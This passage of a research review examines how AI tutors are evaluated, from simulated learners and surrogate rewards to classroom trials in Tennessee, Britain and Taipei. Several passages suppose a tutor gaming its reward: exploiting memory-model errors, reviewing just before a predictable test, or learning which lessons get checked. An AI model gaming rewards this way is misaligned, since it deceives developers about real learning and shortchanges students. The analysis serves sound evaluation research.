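These figures don't isolate the effect of rewarding retention, because AI-Tutor also accounts for drop-out and chooses new words related to those the learner already knows. A version of AI-Tutor that lacks only the retention part of the reward is a better comparison. It also scored significantly lower on the exam, though removing the allowance for drop-out lowered the score more.

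The researchers illustrate the difference with one simulated learner, whom they taught with both versions.

| | With the retention reward | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Words introduced by day 7 | 288 | 326 |
| Words introduced by the end | 781 | 691 |
| Final exam | 63.2 | 51.8 |

Without the retention reward, the tutor introduced words faster at first but then had to spend much of the second half reteaching what the learner had forgotten. If we assume the learner knew none of the words the tutor hadn't introduced, they remembered 81% of the introduced words with the retention reward and 75% without it. Better memory for each word then accounts for about 4 points of the 11-point gap, and covering more words for the other 7. The table describes a single learner, so neither the gap nor this split is an average.

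The evaluation used simulations, and AI-Tutor didn't teach any human learners. The paper's abstract describes "empirical evaluations on 23 million learning records from 33,700 learners", but those learners only supplied the data for the simulations.

The exam was simulated too. The researchers fitted a second copy of LearnSim to other users' records, used its half-life for each word to set the probability of a right answer, and drew the answers at random. The tutor was therefore rewarded for lengthening half-lives and then judged by an exam whose results depended on half-lives. It could still have done badly, since too much reviewing would have left too little time for new words. Using a second set of learners also guards against quirks in the first. But if real forgetting doesn't follow the half-life formula, both copies are wrong in the same way and the exam can't reveal it.

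The exam also covered the same 1,000 words the tutor taught. This matters less in vocabulary than in mathematics, because the aim is largely to know those particular words. The study did not test any equivalent of far transfer, such as understanding a word in an unfamiliar sentence.

### Why a fixed language model can't take a delayed test

A conversational tutor such as TutorRL or EDUARDO trains with a fixed language model as its student, and that student can't forget the way LearnSim does. Suppose a developer waits three weeks before giving it the post-test. If the program keeps the transcript, the student reads the same words it would have read on the first day and, apart from chance, gets the same score. If the program deletes the transcript, the student returns to its score from before the lesson. The wait doesn't affect the result in either case.

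Telling the model to act forgetful doesn't work well either. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine language models. People could repeat about seven digits on average, while every model could repeat twenty. Telling the models to imitate a human participant made no difference on this task, and reminding them that people have limited memory helped only a few models. The researchers warn that an assistant trained with such simulated users is likely to overestimate what people can retain.

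A developer could instead train the simulated student on each lesson, so that the lesson changes the student's parameters and later training can overwrite what it learned. *FOREVER* (2026) cites studies in which language models forgot quickly at first and then more slowly under further training, much as people do. In *Route to Remember* (2026), accuracy on facts stored in a model's parameters fell from 59.9% to 32.4% as it learned from later sessions. But the model forgets only when it is trained on new material, so the developer would have to measure the delay before the test by the number of other lessons, not by days. Every tutoring conversation would need its own training run. The tutor might also learn to repeat one fact in many wordings, if that makes the simulated student retain it better, whether or not the repetition would help a child.

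### Stand-ins for a delayed test

Developers who can't wait for real students to forget have to estimate retention in some other way.

An explicit memory model, such as LearnSim, uses a learner's history to predict recall after any delay. Similar models can guide teaching as well as supply the reward for it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems with lasting memory, describes a tutor called TASA that lowers its estimate of a student's skills as time passes and uses this to decide when to review them. According to the survey, no education benchmark tests whether a system can detect and undo a mistaken estimate.

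Training can teach the tutor to exploit such mistakes. LearnSim's predictions depend on which words the learner has studied, how often and how recently, and whether they knew the word last time. If it overestimates how much some pattern of quick repetition helps memory, the tutor can get a high reward by using that pattern, and nobody will notice the error until real learners take a test. A memory model for a conversational tutor would also have to predict how different explanations affect forgetting, which can't be learned from MaiMemo's records.

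Wang and colleagues tried a simpler memory model, in which a language model reads some material, writes at most four labelled notes, and then answers from the notes alone. This brought its scores closer to people's, especially on short-term memory tasks, but it forgot different things than people do. When recalling digits, it often gave the start of the list and dropped the rest, which people rarely do.

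They also had 100 people read short biographies in several versions, such as one with simpler language and one that repeated the key facts. Given two texts, the best simulated reader correctly predicted which one people would remember better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A tutor trained with this kind of simulated student could earn reward by condensing each lesson into four notes.

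Macina and colleagues hide the tutor's words, but this tests only whether the student wrote down anything useful. The notes stay intact, so a lesson that a child would forget within days can still earn full reward, and the tutor can still dictate a method for the student to copy.

An episode could also span several sessions. The tutor might teach fractions in the first session, move on to other topics, and receive its reward when the student answers questions on fractions after the tenth session. This would measure whether knowledge survives later lessons, and it would give the tutor a reason to let students work alone, since the benefit could appear before the episode ends. However, the program still determines what the student carries from one session to the next. The student would forget nothing if the program kept full transcripts, and keeping a summary instead would make the test partly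 a measure of the summary's quality.

The tutor could game this arrangement by reviewing fractions with the student just before the test, so the test date would have to be unpredictable. Small errors in the simulated student also build up. If it keeps 97% of its knowledge from one session to the next and a real student keeps 95%, the two look almost the same after one session, but after twenty the simulated student has 54% left and the real one 36%.

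Simulations of students already have much larger errors than this within a single conversation. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* compared simulated replies with those of real middle-school students. When the real student made a mistake, the best simulator made the same one only about 8% of the time. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* describes the resulting tradeoff between rewards for individual replies, which are easier to learn from but also easier to game, and rewards for delayed outcomes, which are closer to real learning but noisy and dependent on the simulator.

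Real retention checks can help without slowing every training step. A developer could give some real students a test three weeks after a lesson, and fit a model that predicts the result from what the tutor can observe on the day. Training would then use the prediction as its reward. *Impatient Bandits* (2023), a paper on recommendation systems, names two assumptions behind such a predictor:

- Surrogacy: once we know the early result, the action that produced it tells us nothing more about the later one.
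- Comparability: the link between early and later results in the old data still holds for new cases.

Training a tutor can easily break the first assumption. In the earlier forgetting example, suppose all the old lessons used spaced practice, where students scored 70% on the day and 49% a week later. The predictor learns to multiply the early score by about 0.7. If the tutor then switches to drill, students score 90% on the day, and the predictor forecasts 64%, but the true result is 8%. Because the predictor only rescales the same-day score, it rewards the same thing as an immediate post-test. A milder version of this problem occurred in the Nigerian trial of mixed practice, where forecasts from termly results greatly overstated the end-of-year benefit.

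The later *Impatient Bandits* (2025) treats early results as imperfect indicators instead of assuming that they capture everything. Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, go further and check a limited number of true outcomes. When they check a case, they correct the prediction:

corrected reward = prediction + (true result − prediction) / chance of checking.

When they don't check, they use the prediction unchanged. For example, the drilled lesson has a prediction of 0.64 and a true result of 0.08. If the chance of checking is one in ten, the corrected reward is 0.64 + (0.08 − 0.64)/0.1 = −4.96 when they check and 0.64 when they don't. The average is 0.1 × (−4.96) + 0.9 × 0.64 = 0.08, which is the true result.

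The correction removes the bias but makes individual rewards very erratic. Lee and Kosorok reduce this variation by checking more often when the options they are comparing would act differently and when the early result leaves more doubt. Their guarantee on the total loss from poor choices contains the factor 1 + √(*T*/*B*), where *T* is the number of decisions and *B* the number of checks. The factor is 2 if they check every decision and 11 if they check one in a hundred.

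The method was tested on invented data and on records of video viewing, not on lessons. It also assumes that the true result arrives before the next decision, whereas a retention check takes weeks. A developer would therefore have to train the tutor in rounds, letting it teach many students and waiting for their results before changing it again.

Even then, a tutor could do well by learning to recognise which lessons the developer would check. The later test can also be narrow. If it repeats the practised questions, the tutor only has to help students remember those answers for three weeks.

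### Two kinds of test on three simulated students

Students in a Stanford course on deep reinforcement learning ran a small experiment that shows how much can depend on the simulator. Their tutor chose the topic and difficulty of 50 practice questions from a personal finance curriculum with 16 topics. Training used a fixed collection of about 10,000 simulated sessions for each simulator, and the students changed only the reward at the end of a session:

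- The quiz reward was the expected score on 48 held-out questions.
- The multi-topic reward was the chance of solving problems that each needed two or three topics, averaged over 40 problems.
- The judge reward imitated a language model's opinion of which sessions showed better teaching.

The multi-topic reward favours knowledge spread evenly across topics. A learner with a 60% chance on each of two topics has a 36% chance of solving a problem that needs both. A learner with 90% on one and 30% on the other has the same average but only a 27% chance of solving it.

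They tried all three rewards on three simulated learners. The first learns every topic separately. In the second, a right answer also helps with topics that build on the one practised. The third is a neural network they trained on the second learner's sessions. The table shows success on the multi-topic problems, including for a tutor that copied the recorded sessions without any reward.

| Simulated learner | Quiz reward | Multi-topic reward | Judge reward | Copying, no reward |
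|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate topics | 10.6% | 10.6% | 17.2% | 9.8% |
| Linked topics | 17.1% | 17.2% | 25.1% | 17.5% |
| Neural network | 15.2% | 15.1% | 16.0% | 15.8% |

Switching from the quiz to multi-topic problems barely changed these results or how the tutor taught. Copying did about as well as training on either reward, so the tutor seems to have learned very little from either. The experiment therefore can't show what effect a broader test would have when training works.

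The judge reward changed how many topics the tutor covered, but the direction of the change depended on the learner. Compared with the quiz reward, it spread practice over more topics for the first two learners. For the learner with separate topics, practice went from the equivalent of about two topics to five. For the neural network, it narrowed from about three topics to two. When the students pooled the results for all three learners, these changes nearly cancelled out. Someone who tested only one simulated learner could have confidently concluded either that the reward broadens teaching or that it narrows it, depending on which learner they chose.

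The held-out questions were also a weaker test than they sound, because the simulated learners represent only topics and difficulty, not individual questions. A new question is as easy for them as a practised one on the same topic and of the same difficulty. The tutor could neglect topics, but it could not drill a procedure that works only for a particular question. The learners also do not forget over time, so a test a month later would have given the same scores.

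## Classroom trials that tested AI tutoring later or on new material

Unlike most simulated students, children forget, and they later face questions their tutor never prepared them for. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tested more than 6,000 students in Hamilton County, Tennessee, a week after a single lesson with or without an AI tutor. One of their practice rules made students far more likely to reach a target during the lesson, but it had no detectable effect on their performance a week later.

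### One lesson and a test a week later

In late March 2026, nearly 7,000 students in grades 6 to 8 spent a maths lesson on NUMI, a practice website built for the trial. It showed a short video about a topic, then set two exercises, the second usually harder. About 90% of the students took a short test in class the following week, without help.

When a student logged in, the program made three independent random choices:

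- Topic. Each grade had two. A sixth-grader, for example, practised either dividing fractions or percentages.
- Help. About half the students had an AI tutor next to the exercise. The rest saw a worked solution after a wrong answer, but no AI.
- Rule for moving on. About half had to get three questions in a row right before they could continue, and a mistake reset the count. The others could continue whenever they liked after trying one question.

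The later test had two questions on each of the two topics, all new but of the same type as those in the exercises. Each student had practised only one of the topics, so the two questions on that topic tested both retention and near transfer.

The unpractised half is a control. If one group had done better on both topics, it might simply have had stronger or more motivated students. This half doesn't test far transfer, because a lesson on dividing fractions is unlikely to teach percentages. Percentage scores could stay the same whether a tutor built real understanding of fractions or drilled a procedure.

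A week after the lesson, students with neither the AI tutor nor the three-in-a-row rule got 39.0% of the practised questions right and 33.6% of the unpractised ones, so the lesson itself raised scores by about 5 points.

### Three right answers in a row

The rule is a simple version of mastery learning, the idea that students should keep working on a topic until they understand it. The table below shows its effect on the students without AI. All rows except the last describe the first exercise.

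| Students without AI | Free to move on | Three in a row required |
|---|---|---|
| Questions completed | 5.2 | 9.8 |
| Questions answered correctly | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Minutes spent | 9.0 | 15.7 |
| Reached three in a row | 29.6% | 58.3% |
| Practised questions right a week later | 39.0% | 37.0% |

The rule raised the share of students who got three in a row right by 28.7 percentage points. Later scores were 2 points lower, which is within the margin of error. The largest plausible gain was less than 1 point.

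The rule led students to complete 4.6 more questions on average, but they got only 1.2 more right. Answering more questions also makes a student more likely to get three in a row right by luck. A student who has a 40% chance of getting any question right and learns nothing along the way has a 14% chance of three right answers in a row within five questions, and a 31% chance within ten. Some of the rise could therefore have come from students answering more questions.

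Three in a row is still a good sign of who knows the material. Among students who worked under the rule without AI, those who managed it got the first exercise's question right 44.9% of the time a week later, compared with 25.7% for those who didn't. If the streak itself had caused this gap of about 19 points, then getting 28.7% more students to reach it should have raised the average score by

0.287 × 19.2 ≈ 5.5 points.

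After subtracting the change on the unpractised topic, the measured effect on that question was −1.2 points, and the upper end of the plausible range was 3.3. The streak predicted later success well, but pushing more students to reach it did not produce that success, which is a small-scale example of Goodhart's law. A developer who knew only the correlation might well have chosen the streak as a reward.

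Oreopoulos and colleagues mention other possible explanations. Some students may have understood the material and then forgotten it, or not taken the later test seriously. The rule also left less time for the rest of the lesson, and only 56% of students under the rule started the second exercise, compared with 78% of the others. But lost time can't explain why the rule had no visible benefit on the first exercise, where students spent far longer.

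### Adding the AI tutor to the rule

NUMI's tutor was a language model instructed never to reveal the final answer. Before trying a question, a student could ask for help with the first step, and the tutor would offer a choice between the correct step and a plausible mistake. After a wrong answer, it went through the solution step by step, asking a short question at each one. The researchers expected this tutoring to work best with the rule. A student who must solve the next three questions alone has more reason to listen to an explanation than one who can skip a difficult question.

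Under the rule, students with the AI tutor worked more slowly and completed about three fewer questions in the first exercise. After a wrong answer, their next attempt was right 40% of the time, compared with 32% for students without AI, but they took almost three minutes longer to reach their next right answer. This comparison covers only students who had made a mistake, and the tutor affected who made mistakes, so the two groups may not be fully alike.

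A week later, the students who had worked under the rule scored as follows:

| Question | Without AI | With AI | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised topic, first exercise | 37.0% | 40.2% | 3.2 |
| Unpractised topic, first exercise | 33.9% | 34.1% | 0.2 |
| Practised topic, second exercise | 37.0% | 38.2% | 1.3 |
| Unpractised topic, second exercise | 30.3% | 32.0% | 1.7 |

The gain of about 3 points on the first exercise is marginally significant (p = 0.065). The researchers reasonably emphasise this exercise because almost everyone reached it, whereas the slower pace with AI affected who reached the second one and how much time they had left for it. But with both exercises included, the AI tutor's benefit was only 1.3 points per question larger on practised questions than on unpractised ones. The margin of error is more than 3 points either way, so the true effect could be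 zero or almost as large as that of the lesson itself.

Other checks add little support for the result. Students who had the AI tutor without the rule scored about 2 points lower on practised questions than students with neither, but this difference is also within the margin of error. Among the 2,245 students under the rule whose earlier test scores were available, the AI tutor's gain on the first exercise shrank to 1.5 points (p = 0.46). The researchers report a larger gain, 5.9 points, on the topics they classed as more difficult, and none on the easier ones. But in the later test, students without AI scored much higher on the "more difficult" topics than on the easier ones (44% compared with 30%), so it is hard to tell what this pattern means.

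The rule and the AI tutor look very different depending on when students are tested. Among students under the rule, the tutor did not increase the share who got three in a row and, if anything, slightly reduced it. Someone judging both changes by that target would have kept the rule and dropped the tutor. A week later, the rule had no visible benefit by itself, and the most promising result came from adding the tutor. The evidence for the tutor is weak, but there is fairly strong evidence that the target was a poor guide to the rule's lasting effect.

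### Ordinary chatbots after a week

NUMI's tutor withholds answers, whereas ordinary chatbots usually provide them. In the closest earlier trial, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some high-school students unrestricted access to GPT-4 during maths practice. These students did better during practice but worse on a later test without it. A version that withheld answers avoided this harm but didn't improve learning.

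Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had a more encouraging result with 211 American undergraduates. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Some of them, chosen at random, could use any AI tool they liked. On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, these students scored 6.7 points higher than the others. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, about three-quarters of the original gain.

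How students used AI seems to have mattered. Those who mainly asked it to explain ideas kept their gains on the test. Those who had it write for them produced better essays that day, but this advantage disappeared when they wrote without AI a week later. The students chose how to use the tool, so the two groups may have differed in other ways too. Still, this is the pattern one would expect from solution handover.

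### LearnLM and the next topic

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) tested whether tutoring helped students with a new topic, rather than testing them a week later. Eedi is a British website for school maths. The trial ran for seven weeks in 2025 with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five schools.

Eedi divides its material into short units that build on one another. Students who got a unit's first question wrong received help and then tried the same question again. The trial randomly assigned 91 students to written hints and 74 to tutoring by chat. Each chat session was then randomly assigned to have its messages written by a human tutor or drafted by LearnLM. Human tutors checked every LearnLM draft before sending it, and sent about three-quarters unchanged.

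The researchers compared success on the same question with success on the first question of the next unit, adjusting for students' earlier performance.

| Share answering correctly | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question again | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Human tutoring beat the hints by about 26 points on the repeated question but by less than 5 on the next unit. The questions had four options and students had already ruled one out, so a guess on the repeated question had a one in three chance of being right. A tutor could also lead a student to the right option without teaching much else. Some of this drop is expected, because even excellent help with one topic helps only partly with the next. Still, measuring tutoring by the repeated question alone would greatly overestimate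 how much it helps with new work.

The repeated question also showed little difference between the two kinds of tutoring. LearnLM led the human tutors by 2 points on that question and by 5.5 points on the next unit. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was truly better on the next unit, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better.

That probability may be a little too high. The comparison uses about 700 sessions from no more than 74 students. It also includes only students who started the next unit on the same day, as they did after 75% of sessions with human tutors and 70% of those with LearnLM. If the LearnLM sessions left some struggling students no time to continue, the ones who did continue would look stronger. A separate weakness of the comparison with hints is that the researchers counted tutoring sessions that students cancelled as hints,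 so the hint results include some students who had turned down a tutor.

If LearnLM's advantage is real, it might come from asking students for their reasons. The human supervisors most often edited its drafts to speed up the conversation, typically because LearnLM had asked a student who had found the answer to explain it. One tutor described children who already had the answer and just wanted to leave. Perhaps human tutors working alone let students go sooner, and some of those students had learned the answer but not the idea behind it. The trial did not test this explanation.

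The next-unit question is a held-out item on a different topic, so it checks for narrow teaching better than a repeat of the tutored problem would. It does not measure retention, because students answered it on the day of the tutoring, perhaps only minutes later. The ranking could have reversed a week later, as it did for rereading and self-testing in Roediger and Karpicke's experiments.

An exam at the end of the seven weeks could not have shown whether LearnLM or the human tutors were responsible for students' overall progress, because the same students had sessions with both. The researchers recommend that future trials give each student one kind of support for several months and then use an outside test.

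### Choosing practice problems in Taipei

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, ran a trial with high-school students in a five-month Python programming course in Taipei. The students took a final exam on paper with no devices allowed. They all had the same AI tutor, a GPT-4o chatbot, which the researchers did not train during the trial. The randomly assigned groups differed only in how their practice problems were selected. An algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem for one group, while the other group worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard.

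The algorithm's reward was for matching the difficulty of each problem to the student's estimated skill. It measured skill by how many serious attempts a student would need to solve a standard problem. A language model counted these attempts and ignored changes that only fixed a typo or the layout. The algorithm then calculated how far the student still had to go:

distance left = (attempts needed now − lowest number expected) / (attempts needed at the start − lowest number expected).

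If more than 0.6 of the distance was left, the right choice was an easy problem. Between 0.4 and 0.6 it was a medium one, between 0.2 and 0.4 a hard one, and below that a very hard one. The right choice earned a reward of 1, and each level of error cost 0.25. For example, a student who started out needing five attempts, now needs 2.2 and should eventually need one has

(2.2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.3

of the distance left. A hard problem therefore earns 1, a medium or very hard one 0.75, and an easy one 0.5. Before each choice, the algorithm simulated the next ten problems many times and picked the level with the highest total reward.

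This reward did not use exam results or any other post-test. Chung and colleagues set its thresholds by hand, based on a pilot study and the theory that students learn best from problems slightly beyond what they can do alone. The reward therefore scores the teaching instead of the student, much like the Pedagogical Adaptivity Index. Unlike the index, it changes its target as the student improves, so an algorithm that kept setting easy problems would soon lose points.

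Students with the algorithm scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the exam (plausible range 0.02 to 0.28), which would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The algorithm was not rewarded for exam scores, so the exam works like an audit test, and the gain is unlikely to have come from gaming the reward. Beginners gained the most, at 0.22 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing.

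The two groups completed about the same number of problems. The students with the algorithm spent more time and made more attempts, and this extra effort statistically accounts for nearly all of the gain. But the researchers did not randomly assign the extra effort, so it may not be the cause. The results also exclude about a quarter of the 1,047 students who took part, including those who dropped out and those suspected of cheating. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many students they lost.

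The trial offers only indirect evidence about retention. Students had presumably first met some of the topics months before the exam, but the researchers report only one overall score, so the gain might have come mostly from recent topics.

They also estimate that 0.15 standard deviations equals six to nine months of schooling, based on the 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations that students in strong school systems gain in a year. That benchmark is for general skills, whereas the exam covered the course the students had taken. Gains are usually larger on exams that closely match what was taught, so the comparison probably overstates the algorithm's benefit.

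### Older tutoring systems on two kinds of test

Tutoring programs can produce much larger gains on tests matched to their material than on general tests. In *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016), James Kulik and J. D. Fletcher combined 50 controlled evaluations of older tutoring programs with hand-written hints and feedback rules. The median program raised scores by 0.66 standard deviations compared with ordinary teaching. But the average gain was about 0.73 standard deviations on tests developed locally for an evaluation and only about 0.13 on standardised tests. The larger gain would take an average student to the 77th percentile, and the smaller one to the 55th.

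This looks like the gap between rewarded and audit tests in American schools, but it is weaker evidence of narrow teaching. A standardised test covers at least a year's work, while a tutoring program might teach only a few units of it. If a program teaches a fifth of the material on a standardised test and raises scores on that fifth by 10 percentage points, the overall score rises by only 2 points, even if the students understood that material perfectly. The comparison is also largely between separate evaluations, which differed in their programs and students as well as their tests.

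A test that closely follows the tutoring can't substitute for a general one. In Hamilton County, the test questions were of the same type as the practice questions, and the gain was still only about 3 points. A general maths test would probably have shown no measurable gain after a single lesson, however good the tutor was.

### One study in 88

The Hamilton County trial is the only one of the 88 studies in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* that met the survey's criterion for transfer or delayed retention. The Taipei trial counts as evidence of human learning, which is one level lower. For 49 of the 88 studies, the evidence shows at most that the tutor's teaching looked good.

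Many of the 88 studies were about simulated students or ways of scoring tutors and were not designed to show that anybody learned, so the count is not a failure rate. It is fairer to count only the 34 that reported some result for learners or their tasks, though one in 34 is still very few. The list is also incomplete, since it omits the LearnLM trial. But the criterion accepts either transfer or retention, so the Hamilton County trial qualifies without having tested far transfer.

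None of these trials compared a tutor trained on a narrow post-test reward with one trained on a broad one. NUMI's tutor followed written instructions, and the trial compared students who had it with students who did not. The British trial compared LearnLM against hints and against human tutors. The Taipei trial compared its algorithm with a fixed list of problems. The trials can show that an immediate measure gives a wrong estimate of a method's effect, but not that training on such a measure makes a tutor worse for real students. Macina and colleagues compared the two rewards, but only with simulated students, whose gains on unseen variants were almost the same under both.

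A trial with real students comparing two tutors that differ only in their training reward would have to be large. If each student answered one question a week later and about 38% got it right, as in Hamilton County, researchers would need about 8,200 students to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 percentage points. Asking each student ten questions would reduce this to about 3,000, assuming a correlation of 0.3 between a student's answers to different questions. Some of those questions would also have to test far transfer.
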